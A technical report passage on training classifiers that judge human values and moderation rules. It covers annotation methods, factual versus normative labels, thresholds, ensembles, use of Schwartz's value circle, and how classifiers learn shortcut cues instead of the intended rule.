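ValuesML is mainly prescriptive, because the team trained annotators on shared guidelines and curators settled their disagreements. Scharfbillig and colleagues say they still wanted to leave some flexibility in ambiguous cases, but Touché's files contain only the merged labels. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), researchers usually settle value labels by majority vote or discussion, even though valuing is subjective. A judge meant to predict how individual readers see a text, like the readers of social media posts in Epstein and colleagues' study, needs each person's labels.

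### Recording the guideline behind each label

A label such as Conformity does not show which part of the guidelines led to it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that labellers record the guideline instead of the label. They split the work into two functions:

h(text) → guidelines that apply

r(guideline) → label

People carry out the first step without seeing the possible labels. The researchers write the second step as a fixed table.

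Researchers can change the table later without anyone rereading the texts. For example, labellers might record that a text gives an unwritten custom as a reason for acting. A researcher who uses Schwartz's ten values can map this guideline to Conformity, while one who uses the nineteen values can leave it out of Conformity: rules. This works only if the new boundary falls between two guidelines. If a single guideline covered both laws and customs, someone would have to label those texts again.

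Ruggeri and colleagues compared this method with ordinary labelling on 200 news sentences, processed in two batches of 100. Two people labelled each sentence as subjective or objective, and two others chose from 12 guidelines for each sentence.

| | Ordinary labelling | Recording guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per batch | about 60 minutes | about 150 minutes |
| Alpha for the label, by batch | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
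| Alpha for the guideline, by batch | not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |

The two people who recorded guidelines chose different ones for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these the guidelines led to the same label. Ordinary labelling would have counted those 66 as agreement, so agreement on a label can hide disagreement about the reason. The people who used ordinary labelling said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relied more on their own criteria. With only two people per method, the study cannot show which method gives better labels.

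Recorded guidelines can reveal the same problem in a classifier. Ruggeri and colleagues trained one on social media comments, using a dataset that gives the type of sexism for each sexist comment. The classifier correctly labelled nearly 800 comments in the test set as sexist but chose the right type for only 365 of them. Scoring the label alone would have missed these errors.

### Asking about features or about violations

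Many rules depend on features that people can observe, such as a forum's ban on comments that contain obscene language. To train a judge for this rule, developers can ask labellers whether each comment contains obscene language and count every "yes" as a violation, or ask them directly whether the comment breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two methods give different results.

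They invented four codes, each with three features, any one of which breaks the code.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
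| Forum comments | Negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 objects for each code, using photographs for the first three codes and short comments for the last. Twenty people judged each object under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, they said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any feature. In the normative condition, they read the code, said whether the object violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

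The factual labels produced more violations than the normative labels under all four codes, though the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People also reported 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition, so the gap begins with how they see the features, before they apply the rule.

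Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object separately. The two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, the share was 63.3%. The result for comments is weak evidence by itself, because a test at the 5% level can flag a few per cent of objects by chance. The difference across all the comments together was still statistically significant.

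The researchers added a third condition to test whether people in the normative condition labelled differently because they knew more about the situation. "High skin exposure", for example, may mean something different at the office than at a party. In the third condition, people answered the factual questions after learning the purpose, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a comment was respectful. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

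Further checks ruled out the wording and order of the questions as explanations. Asking whether an object complied with the code, rather than violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A person who misjudges a skirt's length only misdescribes it, but a person who gives a wrong verdict accuses the wearer of breaking a rule. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

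The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels for new objects. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels or removed 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5% and switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, but the comment results varied a lot between training runs.

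These comparisons treat the normative labels as correct. That is reasonable if the judge is meant to reproduce human verdicts, but less so if an organisation wants its rule applied more strictly than people tend to.

The effect may also be larger or smaller in other settings. All the labellers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and lived in the United States or Canada. The codes were much simpler than most real policies. The researchers selected objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random sample would probably contain fewer borderline cases and show a smaller gap.

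Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for what this report calls factual labels, which is easy to confuse with Röttger's use of the term. They consider both of Röttger's methods to produce factual labels, because even the prescriptive group judged whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a rule. Meeting a platform's criteria for hate speech is arguably close to breaking its rule, but the choice of standard is still separate from the choice of question, as these invented questions about a forum comment show.

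| | One written standard | The labeller's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Does it contain a threat, as the guidelines define one? | Do you find it threatening? |
| Normative | Does it violate the forum's rule against threats? | Is it wrong to post this? |

ValuesML's annotators used one written standard to answer the factual question of which value a sentence expresses. Their labels suit a judge that detects whether a value is present. For a judge that decides whether an answer violates honesty, Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest asking labellers directly whether it does. Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend publishing datasets with the exact question that the labellers answered.

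## Training a classifier on labelled texts alone

An encoder classifier has nineteen numbered outputs, one per value, and only the labels in its training data determine what each output stands for. If someone swapped the Security and Hedonism columns before training, the classifier would learn equally well but would label Security texts as Hedonism and Hedonism texts as Security.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, trained standard classifiers of this kind on the English version of the ValuesML collection. They used 44,758 sentences for training, 14,904 for choosing thresholds (the validation set) and the rest for the final test. Each training run took 7 to 12 hours on one small graphics card.

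### From a sentence to nineteen probabilities

The classifier starts from DeBERTa, a language model that already represents general English text as lists of numbers. A new final layer combines these numbers into a raw score z for each value. The sigmoid function then turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probabilities do not have to add up to 1, because a sentence can express several values or none.

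Partway through training, a classifier might give the invented sentence "Residents must obey the curfew so that the streets stay safe" raw scores of 0.4 for Security: societal and −1.1 for Conformity: rules. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25.

Training compares these probabilities with the labels, using a measure of error called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/19) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

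The sum runs over the nineteen values, and y is 1 if the sentence has that value's label and 0 if not. If the annotators gave the curfew sentence both labels, Security: societal adds −ln 0.60 = 0.51 to the sum and Conformity: rules adds −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, so it raises both probabilities and pushes harder on Conformity: rules.

Now suppose that a curator kept only the label "Security: societal", as the dominant value. The label "Conformity: rules" then adds −ln 0.75 = 0.29 to the loss, and training lowers the probability that the classifier gives it. The sentence is the same in both cases, and no step compares it with Schwartz's definition of Conformity.

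### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold changes the verdict on the curfew sentence without any change to the classifier:

| Threshold | Security: societal (0.60) | Conformity: rules (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no | no |
| 0.50 | yes | no |
| 0.20 | yes | yes |

The usual default threshold is 0.5, but it is a poor choice if the goal is a high F1. F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of the number of labels the classifier assigned and the number the annotators assigned. Adding a label that has probability p of being correct therefore raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.34, even adding a label with a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score.

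Yeste and Rosso raised their classifier's macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.317 by replacing the default threshold with a single one tuned on the validation set. For their main system, the best threshold was between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on the training run. Only 18 to 20% of the validation sentences with probabilities in that range carried the value, so a label that barely passes the threshold is usually wrong. The tuned threshold suits a competition scored by macro-F1, but a moderator who acts on each label would probably want a higher one. The tuned threshold also exaggerates how often values occur in a collection.

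A developer can also set a separate threshold for each value. This brought no measurable gain in the measurement study, where macro-F1 was 0.319. In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso used a different rule, maximising recall for each label while keeping precision on the validation set at 0.40 or more. They report that tuning raised the score for one pair of broad value categories from 0.41 to 0.57, but the classifiers that reached 0.57 also received extra features, such as scores from word lists. Tuning raised the plain classifier's score only to 0.43.

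Tuning lowered the plain classifier's score from 0.42 to 0.38 for another pair, which included the rare category Openness to Change. When a category has few examples, the threshold that looks best on the validation set may do so by chance.

### What makes values hard to learn

The training set has 4,006 sentences labelled Security: societal, 2,730 labelled Conformity: rules, 604 labelled Conformity: interpersonal and only 107 labelled Humility. A classifier that gave every sentence a 0.24% probability of Humility would never detect that value, but its average loss for it would be only 0.017. Learning to detect Humility can therefore reduce the loss only slightly.

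Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (*Edward Said at Touché*, 2024) tried to give rare values more influence. They trained classifiers with a loss based on F1 and tested upsampling, which shows the classifier examples of rare values more often. Their system beat the competition's baselines by at least two F1 points, but they attribute this to training on the English translations, so it is unclear how much upsampling helped.

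*Beyond Independent Labels* tested a loss that gives less weight to values that are easy to rule out. This loss gave a macro-F1 of 0.283, compared with 0.293 for ordinary cross-entropy, and its results varied about five times as much between training runs.

Another problem is that the labels may be inconsistent about whether a sentence expresses any value. Annotators found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of this gap may come from the texts, but the language teams probably also differed in how readily they marked a value. The labels do not identify the team that assigned them, so the classifier may learn from one team that a plain report of a meeting expresses a value and from another that a similar report does not.

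Neighbouring values also share much of their vocabulary. Yeste and Rosso found that the classifier often assigns both Security: societal and Conformity: rules to sentences about protecting society, keeping order or respecting the law, when the annotators may have marked only one. They consider many of these answers defensible. The curfew sentence is typical, because "obey" and "safe" point to different values and the label depends on which value a curator found dominant.

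### Detecting any value and naming the right one

In an earlier version of their measurement study, Yeste and Rosso also trained classifiers for the simpler task of detecting whether a sentence expresses any value. Several reached an F1 of about 0.74. The best classifier for the nineteen values, a small ensemble of models, had a macro-F1 of 0.332.

The lower score for naming the value should be read against a lower baseline. About 51% of the test sentences express a value, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67 on whether a sentence expresses one. A program that assigned all nineteen values to every sentence would have a macro-F1 of about 0.06 on naming the value. Compared with these baselines, the classifiers learned a good deal about telling values apart and rather less about whether a sentence expresses one.

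Splitting the work into stages may still seem sensible. A presence gate first removes sentences that appear to express no value, and a second classifier names the values in the rest. Another kind of gate uses Schwartz's eight broad, overlapping categories of the nineteen values. One category, Conservation, includes Security, Conformity and Tradition. If the gate does not detect Conservation, the system deletes any Security or Conformity label, however high its probability. This is a hard gate, because it either keeps a label or removes it.

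Yeste and Rosso prove that a hard gate can never increase recall. Suppose 100 sentences carry the label Conformity: rules, and a classifier finds 50 of them but wrongly adds the label to 50 other sentences. Its F1 is 0.50. If a gate blocks 10 of the 50 correct labels, it must also remove 30 of the 50 wrong ones to keep F1 at 0.50. Each additional gate can block more correct labels.

A gate can also seem to help more than it does. Yeste and Rosso first scored the presence gate only on the validation sentences that passed it, then scored the whole system on all the test sentences. The figures below are macro-F1 scores for detecting opposing pairs of broad categories.

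| Pair of categories | Validation, no gate | Validation, sentences that passed the gate | Test, no gate | Test, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and Self-Protection | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social Focus and Personal Focus | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Openness to Change and Conservation | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

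The large gains in the third column come from scoring an easier set of sentences. The gate removes most sentences without a value. It also removes the sentences whose values it fails to detect, so those misses no longer count as errors. The gains almost disappear on the full test set.

Gates based on the broad categories did not help a classifier identify individual values either. For the values in Conservation, the best gated system scored 0.297, while the best single classifier without a gate scored 0.301. The ungated classifier was significantly better for four of the eight categories, and the gated system was significantly better for none. Most of these differences are small. Yeste and Rosso trained each classifier only once, so they advise caution with differences below one or two points.

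The results apply only to hard gates. A softer system could use a low probability of Conservation to reduce the probability of Conformity without ruling it out. Yeste and Rosso recommend this approach but did not test it.

### Averaging several classifiers

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights of the final layer, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. An ensemble averages their probabilities before applying the threshold, which cancels out some of the random errors.

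In the measurement study, Yeste and Rosso averaged three runs that differed only in this way, which raised macro-F1 from 0.317 to 0.331. They also built an ensemble of different classifiers. One also used counts of word categories, and another also used the two previous sentences and their values. This ensemble reached 0.335, so most of the gain came from averaging and little from the additional information.

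In the study of higher-order values, an ensemble also improved results, raising macro-F1 from 0.321 to 0.342 for the values in Self-Protection. The gain for Conservation, from 0.301 to 0.313, was not statistically significant. A weaker model can help an ensemble if it makes different mistakes, and adding a language model's answers raised the Conservation score to 0.334, even though the best language model scored only 0.258 by itself.

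Averaging classifiers cannot remove an error that they all learn from the same labels. If curators had consistently labelled curfew sentences only as Security: societal, all the classifiers would tend to leave out Conformity: rules, and so would their average.

### Adding Schwartz's circle

Cross-entropy treats every wrong value alike. If the correct label is Security: societal, the loss is the same whether the classifier wrongly adds Conformity: rules or Self-direction: action. Schwartz's theory places Conformity: rules closer to the correct label. In July 2026, *Beyond Independent Labels* tested whether a classifier could use this information.

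The researchers spaced the nineteen values evenly around a circle and defined the distance between two values as:

distance = (2/19) × number of steps along the shorter way round

Security: societal and Conformity: rules are two steps apart, so their distance is 0.21. Self-direction: action is nine steps from Conformity: rules, which gives the largest possible distance, 0.95.

The researchers first added these distances to the training loss in two ways. One version penalised the classifier for giving probability to values far from the correct label. Its macro-F1 was 0.296, compared with 0.293 for ordinary cross-entropy, a difference within the range of chance. When the researchers put the values in a random order around the circle as a control, macro-F1 was almost the same (0.295). The random order also reduced the average distance of the errors at least as much as Schwartz's order did, so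 the penalty had no benefit that depended on his theory.

The other version changed the labels, giving values near the correct one a target between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 fell to 0.165. The targets were probably far too high. They followed the formula e^(−distance²/τ), and even at τ = 0.1, the smallest setting the researchers tried, a value next to the correct one had a target of 0.90. If the correct label was Security: societal, the target for Conformity: rules was 0.64. Training on these targets would teach the classifier to report values that the annotators had left out.

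The researchers also tried using the circle after training, in a stage called decoding. The decoder chooses a set of labels for each sentence by adding up how far each probability is above or below its threshold. It adds a bonus if two labels are within two steps of each other on the circle and subtracts a penalty if they are at least eight steps apart. The adjustments are small. For a value with a threshold of 0.26, the full bonus lowers the threshold to about 0.24 and the penalty raises it to about 0.30.

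One test sentence reports a speaker's view that the countries of a region should eventually join the European Union if they meet its conditions. Its reference label is Conformity: interpersonal, but the classifier returned Self-direction: action and Conformity: rules. The decoder replaced Self-direction: action, a distant error, with the correct label, but kept the incorrect label Conformity: rules.

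The decoder changed only about 2.5% of the test sentences. The researchers compared it with two controls, one using a random order and the other using how often values occur together in the training data.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Wrong labels on the opposite side of the circle | Combined error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | 0.2934 | 50.9% | 0.563 |
| Decoder, random order | 0.2935 | 51.0% | 0.563 |
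| Decoder, co-occurrence | 0.2935 | 51.0% | 0.563 |
| Decoder, Schwartz's circle | 0.2943 | 50.7% | 0.548 |

Macro-F1 stayed level partly because the researchers accepted only decoder settings that kept at least 99% of it on the validation set. The combined score adds the share of wrong labels on the opposite side, the share within two steps of a correct label, and a correlation between how far apart two values are and how often the classifier confuses them. Schwartz's circle improved this score significantly more than either control in all five training runs.

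Most of the improvement came from the correlation. Wrong labels on the opposite side fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while wrong labels close to a correct one rose from 19.1% to 19.5%. The comparison also favours Schwartz's circle, since the score measures closeness on the same circle the decoder uses. The comparison shows that the decoder moves labels in the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the new labels match the annotators' labels better.

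Whether nearer misses are useful depends on the task. If a classifier returns Conformity instead of Security, this matters little to a researcher comparing broad categories such as Conservation, which includes both values, but it doesn't help a judge that has to tell the two apart. The circle places Security and Conformity close together but doesn't describe what either covers, so the classifier still has to learn the boundary from sentences like the one about the curfew.

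## What a classifier learns when the value is only implicit in its examples

Labels on sentences like the one about the curfew show where curators drew the line between Security and Conformity, but not why. In content moderation, too, a traditional safety classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It has to infer the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

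OpenAI had a reason to stress this weakness, because it was announcing a model that reads written policies. But it conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than the new model. Even so, high accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has inferred the right policy, because many policies would have produced the same labels.

### Many rules fit the same labels

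Let D be a set of n texts x with labels y, and let H be all the rules that a classifier could learn. The rules consistent with the data are:

C(D) = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n}

Suppose only three features of a text matter: whether it mentions police or borders, whether it describes protection from harm, and whether it concerns migration. Then there are 2³ = 8 kinds of text. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

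If every Security example has all three features and every other example has none, the labels show how to classify only two of the eight possible combinations of features. C(D) then contains 2⁶ = 64 rules, however many examples the developer has. These rules include "describes protection from harm" and "mentions police or borders".

Real labels contain mistakes, so researchers usually allow for some error. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) considers all toxicity classifiers whose training error is at most (1 + ε) times that of a reference classifier. To estimate this set, the researchers fine-tuned the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and kept the versions close enough to the reference. Classifiers in such a set can assign opposite labels to the same post.

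Training produces only one of these rules, and the developer sees the classifier's score but not which rule it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) explains that the choice of rule depends partly on chance and partly on the model's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it learns most readily.

Models can fit the same training data in different ways that lead to different predictions on data from another source. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in language processing, medical imaging and genomics, among other fields. Models with equally good scores on held-out data behaved very differently on data from elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition of underspecification on the number of these different ways to fit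 the training data.

### A shortcut that scores 95%

In this invented collection of 1,000 texts, half express Security. The cue "mentions police or borders" matches the label in 950 of them.

| | Mentions police or borders | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 475 texts, such as "Police kept the crowd safe" | 25 texts, such as "The guarantee protected savers from ruin" |
| No Security | 25 texts, such as "The police choir released an album" | 475 texts, such as "The chef opened a second restaurant" |

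A classifier that uses only the cue is right on 950 texts, or 95%. Training strongly favours learning the cue because doing so greatly reduces the loss. A classifier that gives every text a 50% probability of Security has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, compared with 0.20 for one that uses only the cue and gives its answers a probability of 95%. The 50 mismatched texts account for most of the remaining loss, and a large model may be able to memorise them without learning what they have in common.

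A second classifier applies the intended meaning of Security but makes random mistakes on 5% of texts, so it also scores 95%. On a new test set of 200 texts from the same source, each classifier should get about 190 right, so they cannot be distinguished by score, even though they would disagree on about 19 of the texts.

About ten of the 200 test texts should be mismatched. The cue classifier gets all of these wrong, while the other gets nine or ten right. A developer could see this difference in the test set, but would have to suspect the cue first to know which texts to check. An overall score of 95% gives little reason to suspect it, because trained annotators in this field often disagree.

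The difference becomes obvious when the cue's frequency changes. Let s be the share of texts that express Security, a the share of those that contain the cue, and b the share of the other texts that contain it. The cue classifier's accuracy is:

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

The table keeps s at one half.

| Texts | a | b | Cue classifier | Intended rule with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
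| The original news sources | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| General news | 70% | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| Local newsletters | 30% | 40% | 45% | 95% |

In the newsletters, texts about Security mostly concern flood defences and jobs, while the police choir and flower borders appear in other texts. The cue classifier does worse than chance on these newsletters. If only the frequency of Security (s) changed, its accuracy would stay at 95%, so a test on texts where Security is rarer would not necessarily reveal its reliance on cues.

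### Four ways to learn the wrong rule

Real classifiers combine many cues, so they seldom fail completely on texts where a correlated cue points to the wrong label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained a classifier on about 269,000 online comments to detect toxicity. It was right on 92.6% of test comments, but on 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, which were divided by label and by which of eight demographic identities a comment mentioned. The paper's program for finding shortcuts picked out ten cues, six of which contained words for demographic identities.

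If no training text links Security to living standards, the labels don't settle whether a sentence like the minister's remark on immigration counts as Security. Shah and colleagues found a simple case of this when they prompted a language model with ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each dialogue had exactly two unknown numbers for the model to ask about, so the examples fitted both "ask about each unknown" and "always ask something first". Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?", even though the prompt also included a written instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

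**Labellers' unstated and conflicting standards.** Labels with the same name can follow different rules. One task in HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, is to decide whether a hateful tweet has a specific target. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that HatEval's guidelines count only individuals as targets, while those of HASOC, a similar collection, also count groups. If a developer merges the two collections, no rule based on the tweet alone can fit both sets of labels. The classifier might instead learn to recognise which collection a tweet comes from. A similar conflict arises if some labellers report whether a text has certain features and others judge whether it violates a rule.

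Users of ready-made classifiers can run into such differences without knowing it. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) ran several of them on YouTube comments posted under news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Fleiss' kappa among the classifiers was between 0.22 and 0.27. About half of the comments were flagged by at least one classifier, but only 0.03% were flagged by all of them. Different thresholds, training texts and ideas of what is offensive could each explain part of this disagreement.

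According to *Case as Judge* (2026), a new moderation policy can make old labels obsolete by adding a label, moving the boundary of an existing one, or changing what happens to a given kind of content. Suppose a forum extends its ban on threats to cover threats against property. Labellers correctly passed "I'll smash your car" under the old policy, and a classifier trained on their labels will keep passing it. That verdict would still count as correct on a test set from the same period. Bang and colleagues note that ideas of sexism have also changed over time.

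### Tests on other collections

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained a classifier on one of three hate-speech collections and tested it on another, in all six combinations. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. The average AUC was 0.672, and it rose to 0.891 after further training on 2,000 labelled texts from the new collection. A prompted language model reached 0.874 without labels from any of the three.

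The low first figure does not necessarily mean that the classifiers relied on shortcuts, because what counts as hate also differs between the collections. In one, Shubeli and colleagues counted a tweet as hateful if most annotators called it merely offensive and at least one called it hateful. Such tweets make up 70% of the hateful examples in that collection. In another, they left out the posts that most annotators called offensive.

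An overall score can also hide the worst failures. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on tweets labelled with Moral Foundations Theory's categories of moral concern, such as care and authority. They then tested it on other tweets and on Reddit comments.

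| F1 score | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Authority | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Non-moral | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

On Reddit, the classifier labelled almost every comment non-moral. It recognized only 4% of the comments that were about care, though it was usually right when it assigned that label. Micro-F1 fell much less than macro-F1 because most of the comments really were non-moral.

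Part of the drop may come from the labels. The Twitter collection has separate labels for care and harm, and the researchers left out the tweets about harm because the Reddit collection has no harm label. If Reddit's annotators put complaints about cruelty under care, the classifier trained on Twitter had seen no examples of them. A classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter did better, with an F1 of 0.46 for care.

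*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares trained classifiers with language models that received only a prompt. The comparison for Schwartz's values used a collection of AI answers to provocative questions. Two models trained on the collection were the most accurate on the collection's own test texts, but the prompted models did best on a separate set of unfamiliar texts, with an accuracy of 0.87.

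Chen and colleagues also trained one language model on different numbers of moral examples and tested it on four new collections. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than prompting alone. With 3,000 examples, it improved on care, authority and fairness but got worse on loyalty and sanctity. Even when the model was trained on 30,000 examples, prompting alone was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons. The prompt includes the name of each category, which gives a prompted model an advantage over an encoder classifier.

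### Asking a model to state the rule it has inferred

An encoder classifier returns only probabilities, but a large language model can write down the rule it has inferred. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how accurate such statements are. They had a model control a newcomer to a simulated community, such as the customers of a café. The community follows a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as leaving by the left door or queuing in a zigzag.

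The newcomer has 200 steps to carry out its own tasks and watch the others. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm. The model updates a written statement of the norm as it goes, then must rely on the final version in new episodes.

The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of episodes in the familiar setting. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its difficulty was mainly in working out the norm rather than following it. The best human result for each of 25 norms averaged 88%, which shows that the tasks were solvable.

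The models often added rules that the true norm did not contain. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were spurious in this way and another 29% merely repeated the task instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Staying out of an area that the newcomer has no reason to enter costs nothing, so a model can succeed while holding a false rule. (GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules into these categories. Human raters checked its scores for the statements as a whole, but not this sorting.)

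The models also failed to use evidence against their rules. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that people must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this rule while others made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. Like the 50 mismatched texts in the Security example, those moves could have ruled out the wrong rule but had no effect.

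Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying common behaviour. They took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave everyone else an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of them perfectly. In one of the other two, it inferred a rule about queueing and right of way from the pauses, and missed the real rule about a forbidden door.

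These norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot have learned them beforehand. A model inferring Security from labelled texts may already have learned a similar idea, so it would probably do better. But that earlier learning could also lead it to apply the ordinary meaning of "security" when the labellers used a narrower one.

### Finding a shortcut

Developers can look for a shortcut by scoring the mismatched cases separately. In the Security example, the cue classifier wrongly reports Security in all 25 texts that mention police or borders without expressing the value, and in none of the 475 other texts without Security. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same comparison for each cue their program finds. To find the cues, a language model proposes surface patterns that a computer can check, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a particular label.

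A difference in these rates is still only a correlation, because texts that mention the police may share other features. Minimal pairs test the cue more directly. Each pair consists of a text and a version with one small change:

| Change | Original | Edited version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue, keep the value | "Police kept the crowd safe" | "Stewards kept the crowd safe" | Security in both |
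| Keep the cue, remove the value | "Police kept the crowd safe" | "Police sang to the crowd" | Security only in the original |

The cue classifier gets both edited versions wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the kind of edit that removes the cue. One language model rewrote each text, a program confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model checked that the meaning was unchanged. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their correct label. They then measured how much the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue.

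Ravuru and Srivastava's results show that a pattern can correlate with a label without being a shortcut for the classifier. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither of the two classifiers they trained depended on this pattern. In film reviews, none of the 13 words and phrases they tested was a shortcut, even though these predicted the label well. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

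The same question arises for Security. Under Yeste and Rosso's guidance, defending borders counts as Security: societal, so the word "borders" is partly a sign of the value itself. Someone has to define Security before calling the word a shortcut, and the labels don't provide that definition.

Minimal pairs test only the cues that a person or program has already identified. The automated search misses patterns that a simple computer check cannot express, such as topic or writing style. An edit may also change more than the cue, and Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect may overstate each cue's importance.

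Testing the classifier on another collection can reveal a problem even if the developer has not guessed which cue the classifier relies on. But a low score could come from a shortcut, unfamiliar vocabulary or different labelling standards, so the developer still has to read the errors. Training several classifiers with different random seeds and comparing their labels can help find texts for which the training examples do not determine the label, but it does not reveal a shortcut that all the classifiers have learned.

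### Whether more varied examples solve the problem

One reply is that developers can rule out wrong rules with better examples. In the three-feature case, eight labelled texts, one for each combination of features, would reduce the 256 possible rules to one. Shah and colleagues describe a program that plays a simple computer game, collecting apples and using shields against monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in its short training games, and the program went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training it on longer games, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

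*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to a safety classifier. If every training text that mentions "chlorine gas" or "firearm" is unsafe, the classifier can learn to block the words. Its developers wrote harmless texts with the same vocabulary, such as questions from a scholar's or defender's point of view, so the words alone no longer predict the label. But if the harmless texts all sound scholarly, a classifier might learn to pass dangerous requests written in an academic tone.

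Balancing the existing examples can also help. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of their toxicity classifier on equal numbers of comments with and without each cue, for each label. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The classifier still got more than a quarter of the comments in its worst group wrong.

A varied set of examples becomes harder to build as the number of relevant features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million combinations, more than any developer can label. Classifiers work in practice because their inductive bias favours some rules over others, but it may favour a simple cue over the intended value. In the short games with monsters, the program sometimes ate apples and never received a reward for picking up a shield, so its training contained the information it needed. But examples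 that rule out a shortcut may have little effect if they are rare.

More examples from the same source are also a poor substitute for varied ones. Shubeli and colleagues adapted two classifiers to HatEval with 2,000 of its human labels, along with labels from a language model. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.871 and 0.865 on test tweets drawn from HatEval's training data, but only 0.657 and 0.683 on its official test set. Earlier research found that annotators labelled tweets with certain hashtags and terms as hateful at different rates in the two sets. Shubeli and colleagues did not test whether this caused the drop, but a classifier that relied on those terms would show a similar one.

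Varied examples do not help if their labels follow conflicting standards or an outdated policy. A forum that now bans threats against property could collect thousands of varied posts about smashed cars, but it would still have to tell the labellers that the rule has changed.

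## Classifiers that read the definition

A forum that extends its ban on threats to cover property can add the new rule to the judge's input. The judge should then reject "I'll smash your car", which the old policy allowed, without needing new labels or retraining.
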